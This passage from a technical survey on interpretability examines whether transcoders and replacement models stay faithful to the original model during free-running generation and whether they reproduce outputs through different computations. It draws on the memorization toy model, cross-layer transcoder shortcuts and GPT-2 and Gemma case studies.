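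The first two tests use teacher forcing, which means that at every position both models receive the given text so far, regardless of what they would have generated. Suppose the original model generates "3 × 4 is 12" during a calculation, and the replacement gives "12" a probability of 95% and "11" a probability of 5%. A teacher-forced test records a small disagreement and then supplies "12", so the later steps follow from the correct value. In free-running generation, the replacement would continue from "11" in about one run in twenty. The original might correct such an error, but a teacher-forced test doesn't show whether the replacement would.

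Teacher-forced scores can still be a good guide to generation. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) describes tests of models that fill in a text's characters several at a time, using different rules for choosing which positions to fill next. The rules ranked the same when the models generated freely as they did under teacher forcing. However, the tests compared ways of using a model and did not measure how closely a replacement model follows its original.

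### The KL divergence between whole texts

The KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions, introduced earlier, extends to whole texts. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, as a product over tokens. For the original model $P$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

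where $y_{<t}$ is the output before position $t$. The replacement $Q$ has a product of the same form. The logarithm of the ratio of two products is a sum, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}.$$

For any given prefix $y_{<t}$, averaging the log ratio over the original's choices of $y_t$ gives the ordinary per-token KL divergence. Therefore

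$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big) \Big].$$

The KL divergence between the original and replacement models' distributions over whole texts is the expected sum of the per-token divergences on prefixes sampled from the original model. An average over web text doesn't measure this, because people wrote the prefixes. If the average were 0.012 nats per token on web text and 0.042 on the original model's own responses, the divergence over a 500-token response would be 21 nats, but the web-text average would give 6. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of pruned neurons with transcoders used web text and only base models, so their ranking could change on text that a chat model writes.

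Even the correct sum doesn't measure how serious the differences are. Suppose that at each token the replacement has a 1% chance of starting an endless loop of repeated text, which the original never does, and otherwise has the same next-token probabilities as the original. On text written by the original, the KL divergence is $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$ nats per token. A replacement that is slightly more likely to write "large" than "big", where the original is more likely to write "big", could have the same score. But over 500 tokens, the chance that the first replacement avoids the loop is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Because the original never loops, its text contains no prefixes from inside a loop, however much of it is sampled.

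The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, fixes this. It equals the same kind of sum with the models' roles swapped, so its prefixes come from the replacement. In the loop example it is infinite, because the replacement generates texts to which the original assigns zero probability. A test on text generated by the original and a free-running test therefore estimate different directions of the same divergence, so neither test can replace the other.

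### How long do the two texts stay identical?

If a replacement agrees with the original's top token 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 tokens in a row match is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

For 1,000 tokens, the chance that every token matches is about two in a billion. Half of the texts would differ by the 35th token. Almost every long response can therefore differ even when the per-token score looks excellent.

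Real errors aren't independent, because some texts are much harder to copy than others. Suppose the replacement agrees with the original model on every token in half of the responses and on 96% of tokens in the rest. Average agreement is still 98%, but about 51% of the 100-token responses match completely, which is more than if the errors were spread evenly across all responses.

The 13% estimate also requires measuring agreement on text the original model generated. The first divergence is the first position at which the two models' outputs differ. Under greedy decoding, where each model always writes its most likely token, a teacher-forced test on the original's output finds this position exactly, because the replacement would have written the same tokens up to that point and so had the same input. After that position, the test no longer shows what the replacement would write. Agreement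 on web text can't locate the first divergence, because neither model would have written that text.

Whether one error leads to more depends on how strongly later tokens depend on earlier ones. Majumdar describes this with a matrix that records how much information each output token carries about every other token, given the prompt. The accumulated generation error has an upper bound if only nearby tokens are related, and a lower bound if distant tokens are related as well. Majumdar's theory compares a model's output with a correct target, but the same reasoning should apply when comparing a replacement model's output with the original model's. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence, but this seems doubtful for long programs, where a call must match a definition hundreds of lines away.

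Two answers can differ from the first token and still mean the same thing, as "The total is 12" and "That makes 12" do. Majumdar makes this point about programs, which can pass the same tests despite having different variable names, formatting or even algorithms. Conversely, two long answers may differ only by the word "not" and contradict each other.

### How decoding settings change the result

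The comparison also depends on how each model turns probabilities into text. Under greedy decoding, the text changes if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied and their order reverses. Rounding differences between hardware can reverse a very close tie even in the original model, so researchers should first compare the original with itself.

When the models sample instead, their outputs often differ even if the models are identical. Take a position where the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06. Two independent samples from it match with probability

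$$0.48^2 + 0.46^2 + 0.06^2 \approx 0.45.$$

Over ten such positions, two samples from the original model would match only 0.03% of the time. Counting matches between one sample from each model would therefore make a perfect copy look unfaithful.

One solution is to draw many responses from each model and compare how often they are correct, how long they are or what they recommend. Another is to give both models the same random numbers. For each token, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities, and each model writes the token whose segment contains the shared random number. Identical models then write identical texts. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, and the replacement gives them 0.46, 0.48 and 0.06. The models choose differently only when the number falls between 0.46 and 0.48, which happens 2%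 of the time. Once the texts differ, the models have different inputs, and sharing random numbers no longer keeps their choices similar.

The model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. The table shows how temperature affects the two imperfect replacements from the earlier comparison of KL divergence and top-1 agreement. One reverses the near tie, and the other is overconfident, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each entry is the lowest rate at which the replacement's choice can differ from the original's, across all ways of sharing random numbers between them.

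| Decoding setting | Near tie reversed | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2% | 42% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4% | 48% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 21% | 40% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The near-tie replacement does better at all three temperatures and worse under greedy decoding, so a result at one setting doesn't necessarily hold at another. High temperatures raise a different problem, because the models generate unlikely tokens more often and soon have to continue text unlike anything in the transcoders' training data.

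Some systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, it keeps two tokens for the original and one for the overconfident replacement. The replacement then gives zero probability to a token that the original produces almost half the time, and the KL divergence from the original is infinite. Researchers who discard tokens need to say whether they computed KL divergence before or after doing so.

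Longer outputs give the texts more tokens in which to diverge, so a report of first divergence or sequence KL needs to include the output length. The replacement also generates the token that ends a response, so it can stop early and have fewer chances to make mistakes. An average over all tokens gives a 10,000-token response a hundred times the weight of a 100-token one. Plotting the scores by position reduces both problems compared with a single average.

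### What to measure after the texts diverge

Once the two texts differ, comparing them token by token reveals little. Researchers can instead measure task success, the share of responses that solve a problem or pass a check. Equal success rates can hide disagreements, just as equal losses can. If each model solves 70 of 100 problems, as few as 40 may be solved by both. Reporting how often one model succeeds where the other fails would reveal these disagreements.

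Researchers can also measure the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in the rollout, which is the text that the replacement writes. At each position, both models receive the replacement's text so far. A rising divergence suggests that the replacement is moving into text where it copies the original less well.

A falling KL divergence curve can reflect repetitive text rather than better faithfulness. Language models tend to continue patterns, so after a sentence has appeared five times in a row, the original model may also predict a sixth. The KL divergence could then be near zero even though the original would never have started the loop. Scoring generated text with another language model has a similar problem, since repetitive text is easy to predict. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* scores its samples with a separately trained model and also compares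 their character frequencies with those of ordinary text, to check whether a good score came from degenerate output.

### Sparse adapters in a reasoning model

The nearest thing to a free-running test of a language replacement comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They wanted to explain how training for reasoning had changed a model, so they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. In each of the reasoning version's 28 layers, they replaced the MLP with two parts:

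$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

The base model's MLP is unchanged, and the adapter $T$ is a transcoder with 8,192 features that learns only the difference. Attention and embeddings come from the reasoning model. Because the adapters approximate only a change, they can be very sparse, averaging 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer.

These adapters trained together inside the replacement model, so each one's inputs already contained the errors of earlier layers. Most of the transcoders described so far trained one layer at a time on the original model's activations. The adapters' loss covered hidden states, final predictions and sparsity. The training text came from a third model, QwQ-32B.

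Hu and colleagues first scored the replacement on 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written. The table shows how often each model's top token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Top-1 disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2 |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs and no adapters | 28.5 |
| With the sparsest adapters | 13.6 |
| With the densest adapters | 9.2 |
| With ordinary MLPs fine-tuned to match | 8.5 |

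The last row shows roughly the best result this training data allows when sparsity isn't required, and the densest adapters come close to it.

They then let the models write their own answers to three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The adapter models' responses were about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 problems to around 13,000 on AIME25 competition problems. The adapter models typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. If training had raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, for example, they would score between 60% and 76%. The fine-tuned MLPs left a similar gap, so Hu and colleagues attribute it to the training data and not to the adapters' sparsity.

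These results show that a response can differ from the reasoning model's in wording and still succeed at the task. With 9.2% disagreement and independent errors, the chance of matching the reasoning model's greedy output for 100 tokens would be about 0.006%. Practically every response must have differed early on, yet many still reached the right answer thousands of tokens later. Token agreement can also overstate how well a model reasons. The model without adapters agreed with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens but showed little sign of reasoning when it generated its own text.

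Measuring only accuracy can also miss a large change in behaviour. When Hu and colleagues removed the adapter features that produce hesitation words such as "wait", responses became less than half as long, but accuracy fell on only one of the four benchmarks.

The adapters don't show that a full replacement model could write this well. Every layer still contains a dense MLP from the base model, which can already produce fluent text, so the sparse part only has to supply what reasoning training changed. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports that replacing a single MLP with a transcoder raised the loss of Pythia-160M to that of a checkpoint with only a quarter of the training. The researchers, who wanted to replace transcoder features with written explanations, stopped at one MLP because they thought rewriting all of them would probably make the model unusable.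 They didn't test this, and Pythia-160M is a very small model.

### Transcoders at every step of image generation

In *DifFRACT*, Artyom Mazur, Nina Konovalova and Aibek Alanov ran a more direct test on image generation. Each denoising step of a diffusion model works on the previous step's output, so errors can carry over. The researchers replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders at every denoising step, without error terms, and let the model produce complete images. The MLPs came from 16 blocks, each with one MLP for the image and one for the prompt. Attention and normalization ran as usual.

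They did this for 512 prompts on FLUX.1 schnell, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium. For each prompt, they compared the original and replacement models' final latents, the arrays of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The table gives means, with medians in brackets.

| Model | Denoising steps | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error | Active features per image position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
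| FLUX.1 schnell | 4 | 0.784 (0.796) | 0.479 (0.431) | 82–605 of 49,152 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 | 0.838 (0.861) | 0.481 (0.429) | 137–584 of 49,152 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 40 | 0.922 (0.931) | 0.191 (0.161) | 867–2,986 of 24,576 |

The researchers also show ten pairs of images for FLUX.1 schnell. The replacement's images keep the layout, objects and style of the originals, and differ mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The researchers conclude that the two models generate qualitatively the same images.

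The numbers support a weaker claim, because a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.784 to its target misses about 39% of the target's squared length even after the best rescaling. How bad this is depends on how similar the latents of two different images usually are. Comparing the latents of images the original model generates from the same prompt but different starting noise would provide a baseline. Asking people whether each pair of original and replacement images shows the same objects in the same places would test the claim about content more directly.

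Stable Diffusion's higher score doesn't show that transcoders suit it better. Its image transcoders have a dictionary half the size but several times as many active features, because the researchers kept the same sparsity penalty even though Stable Diffusion's activations are much smaller. Its squared error isn't comparable with the other models' either, since each model has its own latent space.

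*DifFRACT* calls these full replacement models, but much of each network remains original. FLUX.1 keeps its original MLPs in 41 of its 57 blocks, and Stable Diffusion keeps them in 8 of 24. These blocks come after the replaced ones, so they may correct some of the errors from the replacements.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how generation can magnify an error. The researchers used a local replacement model, with error terms, at just one of the four steps of FLUX.1 schnell and the original model at the other three. This should change nothing except rounding. Replacing the last step gave a squared error of 0.00008 in the final latent. Replacing the first step gave an error of 0.025, about 300 times as large, because the later steps amplified the small initial difference. The cosine similarity was still 0.985, so the images looked almost the same.

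FLUX.1 dev, with transcoders at all 50 steps, ended closer to its original than schnell did after four steps, so more steps don't necessarily mean larger errors. Each of dev's steps changes the image less, which may give later steps more chance to correct earlier errors. But the two models' transcoders also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

Guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely, can magnify errors too. Stable Diffusion computes one prediction $c$ with the prompt and another, $u$, without it. At the guidance scale of 4.5 used here, it combines them as

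$$u + 4.5\,(c - u) = 4.5\,c - 3.5\,u.$$

If the transcoders cause the same error in both predictions, the result has that error once, but if the errors are equal and opposite, the result's error is eight times as large. A faithfulness result for an image model therefore needs to include the guidance scale, just as one for a language model needs to include the temperature.

The image results show that a partly replaced network can work on its own output for dozens of steps without breaking down, but they are much weaker evidence about language models. An image generator adjusts the whole latent at every step, so a small error can remain small or disappear. A language model generates one token at a time and normally can't revise it, so a slightly different probability either has no effect or changes a token that all the later text is conditioned on. A long response also takes thousands of steps,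 compared with 4 to 50 for the image generators.

### The missing test for language models

Existing results and tools don't show whether faithfulness holds while the model generates text. Ameisen and colleagues found that a full replacement matched the original model's next token 50% of the time, but they tested only a single next token on filtered prompts. That rate therefore can't be used to predict how long the two models' generated texts would stay the same. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues can generate many tokens while a user holds a feature at a chosen value, which shows what the feature does but doesn't test how well an uncorrected replacement generates text.

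A useful test would have to run without error terms, because a local replacement model that includes them and is rebuilt for every new token would generate the same text as the original model.

The researcher would choose both open-ended prompts and prompts with checkable answers, and have the original model and the full replacement each write a response. Both models would then score both responses, which gives the KL divergence at every position on each model's own text. Greedy decoding would show where the two responses first diverge. Sampling many responses per prompt at the temperature people normally use would show whether the models differ in task success, response length or repetition.

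Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. Sampling from the original model again with a new random seed would show how much variation to expect from a perfect copy. Testing a smaller model from the same family, with about the same KL divergence from the original on web text as the replacement has, would show whether the replacement stays more faithful during generation than an ordinary imperfect model does.

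One could also switch models partway through generation. Suppose the replacement generates the first 200 tokens, and each model then continues from them separately. If only the original solves the problem, the early text was good enough and the replacement failed later. If neither solves it, but both do when continuing from the original's first 200 tokens, the replacement had already gone wrong in its opening.

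## Can a transcoder give the right outputs by a different computation?

A transcoder can reproduce a component's output almost perfectly and still compute it differently. The clearest evidence comes from small models whose computation researchers know in advance, because they wrote the weights by hand or designed the architecture to expose each step. Researchers don't have this knowledge of ordinary language models, so the evidence there is indirect.

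The problem is specific to transcoders. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that an SAE's features can describe the activations awkwardly without being misleading, since an SAE isn't meant to represent how the model produced them. A transcoder is meant to represent that process because it replaces a computation.

### A feature that memorizes one input

The original model in Olah's experiment is a single layer that returns the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

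$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is $-0.4$, the first neuron returns 0 and the second returns 0.4. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learns almost exactly these two features per coordinate. With an ordinary L1 penalty, which sums the activations, it uses spare capacity to learn duplicate features.

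Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned a new feature for it, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature's activation on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes $p$, which is the correct output. One feature now does the work of three. It is silent on almost every other input, because the first three coordinates have to add up to more than 2 to activate it. But the original model treats $p$ like any other input, so the feature represents a step that the original doesn't take. The same feature would be faithful if the original had memorized $p$, as language models memorize some texts.

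The ordinary features change too, because memorizing $p$ makes the activations sparser only if these features switch off on $p$. Olah found that the features for the first three coordinates had rotated so that they did. For instance, a feature for $x_1$ could read the direction $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \dots)$. Its activation is 0 on $p$ and correct on $(0.8, 0, 0, \dots)$, but on $(0.8, 0.6, 0, \dots)$ it is 0.5 instead of 0.8, so memorizing $p$ distorts the transcoder's behaviour on other inputs.

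Memorization requires both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that their product determines whether the memorizing feature appears. A simple calculation suggests why. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data and each active feature adds a penalty of $s$, then replacing three active features with one reduces the average penalty per input by $2rs$. The feature lowers the total loss when this reduction exceeds the loss from the extra errors elsewhere, and doubling $r$ increases the reduction as much as doubling $s$.

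To detect such features, Olah measures how far a feature's output on $p$ points along $p$ and subtracts the furthest it points along any one of the three coordinates. A feature that writes $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$ on $p$ scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$. One that writes $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ would get a negative score, which Olah counts as zero. Olah calls this a crude definition of memorization, and it works only because the experimenter knows which input to look for.

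### Comparing Jacobians

On $p$ itself, both models give the same output, so reconstruction error can't reveal the memorizing feature. The two models do react differently to small changes in $p$. The Jacobian records these reactions. It is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the Jacobians of the original model and of the transcoder with the memorizing feature are

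$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three.

Comparing the weights directly would be harder, because many sets of weights describe the same network. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer avoids this ambiguity because it is the sum of each active neuron's output weights times its input weights, which neither change affects.

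Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the example it is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, but the penalty equals, up to a constant factor, the average over random vectors $v$ of

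$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|_2^2.$$

Each term needs only a Jacobian-vector product, which takes little compute. To check that the average is right, let each entry of $v$ be +1 or −1 at random. The squared length is 12 for the two sign patterns in which all three signs agree and 4 for the other six, so the average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$.

With this penalty, the memorizing feature disappeared. The repair was incomplete, since the features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

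A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty while still memorizing. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian a great deal while barely activating. Adversarial attack researchers call a similar problem gradient masking. For example, a transcoder could keep the memorizing feature and add one that reads $(0, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$ with a bias of $-1.999$ and writes $(-1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The new feature's activation on $p$ is only 0.001, so it hardly changes the output, but it changes the first row of the transcoder's Jacobian from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 0)$. Two more such features fix the other rows, so the Jacobians match on $p$ even though the memorizing feature is still there.

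An L1 penalty favors this arrangement because its activations on $p$ add up to 1.003, compared with 3 for the faithful solution. Penalizing the number of active features would favor the faithful solution, which uses three features instead of four. The tanh penalty is closer to a count, so it makes the problem less severe. Olah also suggests penalizing the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, measured by the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. That penalty would be about 7.2 for this arrangement and 3 for the faithful solution.

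In a real model, an exact match between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP may not be desirable. If one active feature uses 10 neurons in superposition, Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for the other features that share its neurons. A good transcoder should leave out the weak ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in a language model, but nobody knows how much mismatch these omissions justify there.

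Olah describes the note as very preliminary and has low confidence in all of its claims. The claim that the memorizing feature exists is safer, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The idea that Jacobian matching would help in a language model is based on one layer that computes absolute values.

The note also gives a reason to expect only limited divergence, which is that each transcoder has to predict the true output after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm, and the same might hold for a model and its transcoders. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They must also match every layer's output, but a feature from an early layer can supply a later layer's output directly.

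### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives an example. The researchers built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. They chose the weights by hand, so they knew every step. The first layer has four neurons,

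$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

and the second has one,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and either $g$ or $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer subtracts 1 from the sum of these four values, so it returns 1 only if the values differ within both pairs. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The table shows how the network processes two inputs.

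| Step | a, b, c, d = +1, −1, −1, +1 | a, b, c, d = +1, −1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | True | False |
| First layer: e, f, g, h | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second layer, before ReLU | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Second layer: i | 1 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature.

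The CLT can do this by acting as a lookup table. One first-layer feature can have the activation $\text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$, which is 1 on the true input in the table and 0 on the other 15. One of the feature's decoders writes $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the first layer's output, and the other writes $i = 1$ to the second layer's output. For the false input, another first-layer feature, $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c + d - 3)$, writes $e = 1$ to the first layer's output and nothing to the second's. Twelve features of this kind, one for each input on which any neuron is active, reproduce the whole network without computing the answer from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

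The trained CLT compressed its table into eight features. Four correspond to the four input combinations whose answer is true. The other four each detect a pair of equal inputs and cancel the outputs that would be wrong in that case. On a true input, a single feature sets the outputs of both layers. On a false input, two or three features are active, and their contributions combine to give the right values of $e$ to $h$ and $i = 0$.

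The difference shows when a researcher sets $e$ to 0 in the residual stream after the first layer, on the true input. In the original network, the second layer then computes $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and the answer becomes false. In the replacement, the first-layer feature has already supplied $i = 1$, so the answer stays true. The researchers confirmed that cutting the connection between the original network's two layers breaks that network.

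A per-layer transcoder can't use this shortcut, because its first-layer features write only to the first layer's output. When the researchers trained per-layer transcoders on the same network, the second-layer transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only when the answer was true. Its reconstruction was also perfect, so reconstruction scores could not distinguish the faithful transcoder from the unfaithful one.

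### Why the shortcut costs less

The CLT has to reconstruct the first layer's output in any case, so some first-layer features must be active. Giving those features decoders for later layers adds little to the loss. A faithful solution with one feature per neuron has three active features on each of the four true inputs (two in the first layer and one in the second), one on each of the eight inputs where exactly one pair differs, and none on the remaining four. It averages $(4 \times 3 + 8 \times 1)/16 = 1.25$ active features per input, while the twelve-feature lookup table averages $12/16 = 0.75$.

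A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so giving a feature more decoders doesn't count against the limit. The usual CLT penalty depends on decoder length, but it joins all of a feature's decoders into one vector before measuring it. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a total length of $N$. The penalty's tanh function further reduces the penalty on the combined vector. With the scaling constant set to 1, the penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.94$ for the true input's lookup feature and $3 \tanh(1) \approx 2.28$ for the three features of the faithful solution.

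The researchers' preferred remedy is to measure each layer's decoder separately and add up the lengths. This works best where tanh is nearly linear, and makes almost no difference where tanh has levelled off. The lookup feature's total length rises from 1.73 to 2.41, but its penalty rises only from 0.94 to 0.98. Someone who tried the remedy on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported, in reply to the researchers, that it hardly changed how active features were distributed across layers. This was one informal attempt, but the result fits the arithmetic. Allowing a feature to write only to the next few layers would be a firmer restriction and would require fewer decoders, but the researchers haven't tested it.

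The toy network makes shortcuts unusually easy. It has 16 possible inputs, and the CLT has 32 features per layer, enough to give every input its own feature. With 20 independent true-or-false inputs, giving each combination its own feature could take over a million features, and a faithful description might need far fewer. The researchers acknowledge that larger problems may force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps. The experiment shows that the training loss can reward skipping a step, but not how often this happens in a language model. Shortcuts seem most likely for short, frequent token sequences, since a modest number of features could cover them.

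### Signs of the same bias in language models

If CLTs tend to move computation into early layers, more of their features should be active there. To test this, the researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both kinds had 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers. The researchers trained all layers jointly for both kinds, so joint training can't explain the difference.

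A well-behaved CLT should also produce an uneven distribution, because representing a persistent concept only once moves active features towards the start of the network. The result matches the researchers' prediction, but doesn't show whether the CLT skipped steps or correctly merged duplicate features.

Their next test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, with a public CLT from Hanna and Piotrowski and the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. They took all edges with positive weight that contributed to the most likely next token and calculated what share came from features up to each layer. The share grew roughly in proportion to depth with the per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT nearly all came from the first two layers.

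Again, the measure itself is biased towards the early layers in a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues note that an edge from a cross-layer feature combines the effects of its decoders at every layer it writes to. A feature that reads at layer 1 therefore counts entirely as layer 1, even if most of its effect comes from writing at layer 20. Different groups also trained the two sets of transcoders, using different methods. The size of the test is unclear too, because the researchers' online account gives 60 prompts in the text and 45 in the figure caption.

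The strongest evidence from a language model concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B can recite. The word after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" is "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The graph suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds some memorized information about the licence.

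The verb-list features appear to be general. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed the features in the negative direction, the model's prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence, the same intervention moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph. The graph's feature for "sell" gets most of its input from features in the first two layers, which identify individual tokens or are active on nearly all text. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the licence without using grammar.

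The steering results favour the per-layer account, since changing the verb-list features affects grammar in text that the model can't have memorized. But steering shows only that the model responds to a direction, not that it computes and uses this feature when it recites the licence. The features also missed 9 of the 20 verb lists. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right, in which case the intermediate step is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

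One reader objected that the case shows only that this CLT missed this feature, and that a CLT with more features or different training data might have included it. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the omission isn't an isolated case, because the sparsity loss rewards such solutions, and that more case studies were under way. The abstract of the ICML paper describes the same two kinds of evidence, the Boolean network and the comparison in language models, and still calls the second preliminary. Researchers could largely settle the objection by retraining CLTs of several sizes on the same text as a matching set of per-layer transcoders and checking whether the verb-list features return.

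### When merging layers helps

CLTs were designed to address a problem with per-layer graphs, which can contain long chains of features that all represent the same thing. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this path with features in layer 1. Such merging is an important reason paths are shorter in CLT graphs.

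A shorter path is easier to read and less likely to break. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, the path ends there at an error node. If each of the seven features had an independent 10% chance of being missing, the path would be complete only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the time.

The same merging can hide part of the computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

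A merge is harmless if several layers just add to the same direction, because they then act like one large MLP that a single feature describes well. It removes a real step if a later layer reads an intermediate result and turns it into something else, as with $e$ to $h$ in the Boolean network. A researcher can look for this by checking whether the early layer writes in a very different direction from the later one. A more direct test is to block the later layer from reading the earlier layer's contribution, while leaving that contribution in the residual stream for the rest of the network. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce each other, and fail if the later one depends on the intermediate result. For the Copenhagen prompt, this means blocking the Copenhagen features' effect on the Denmark features in the original model and checking whether the final answer weakens.

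Olah separates concerns about mechanism from concerns about simplicity. A researcher can still learn true things about the model from a graph with seven nearly identical features, though it is tedious to read, but not from a neat graph of the wrong mechanism. On that view, a CLT is useful for producing hypotheses, and any claim that the original model lacks a step needs to be checked with per-layer transcoders or an intervention.

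### Do transcoders recover known neurons?

The Boolean and absolute-value models process a few numbers, so it is uncertain how much they tell us about language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, published in October, offer a test on text. They trained a small language model whose MLPs already have the form of a transcoder:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

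The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active on any token. Most of the neurons the researchers examined respond to something recognizable, such as planning verbs or loud noises. A transcoder with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time could copy such an MLP exactly, so any difference between them comes from training.

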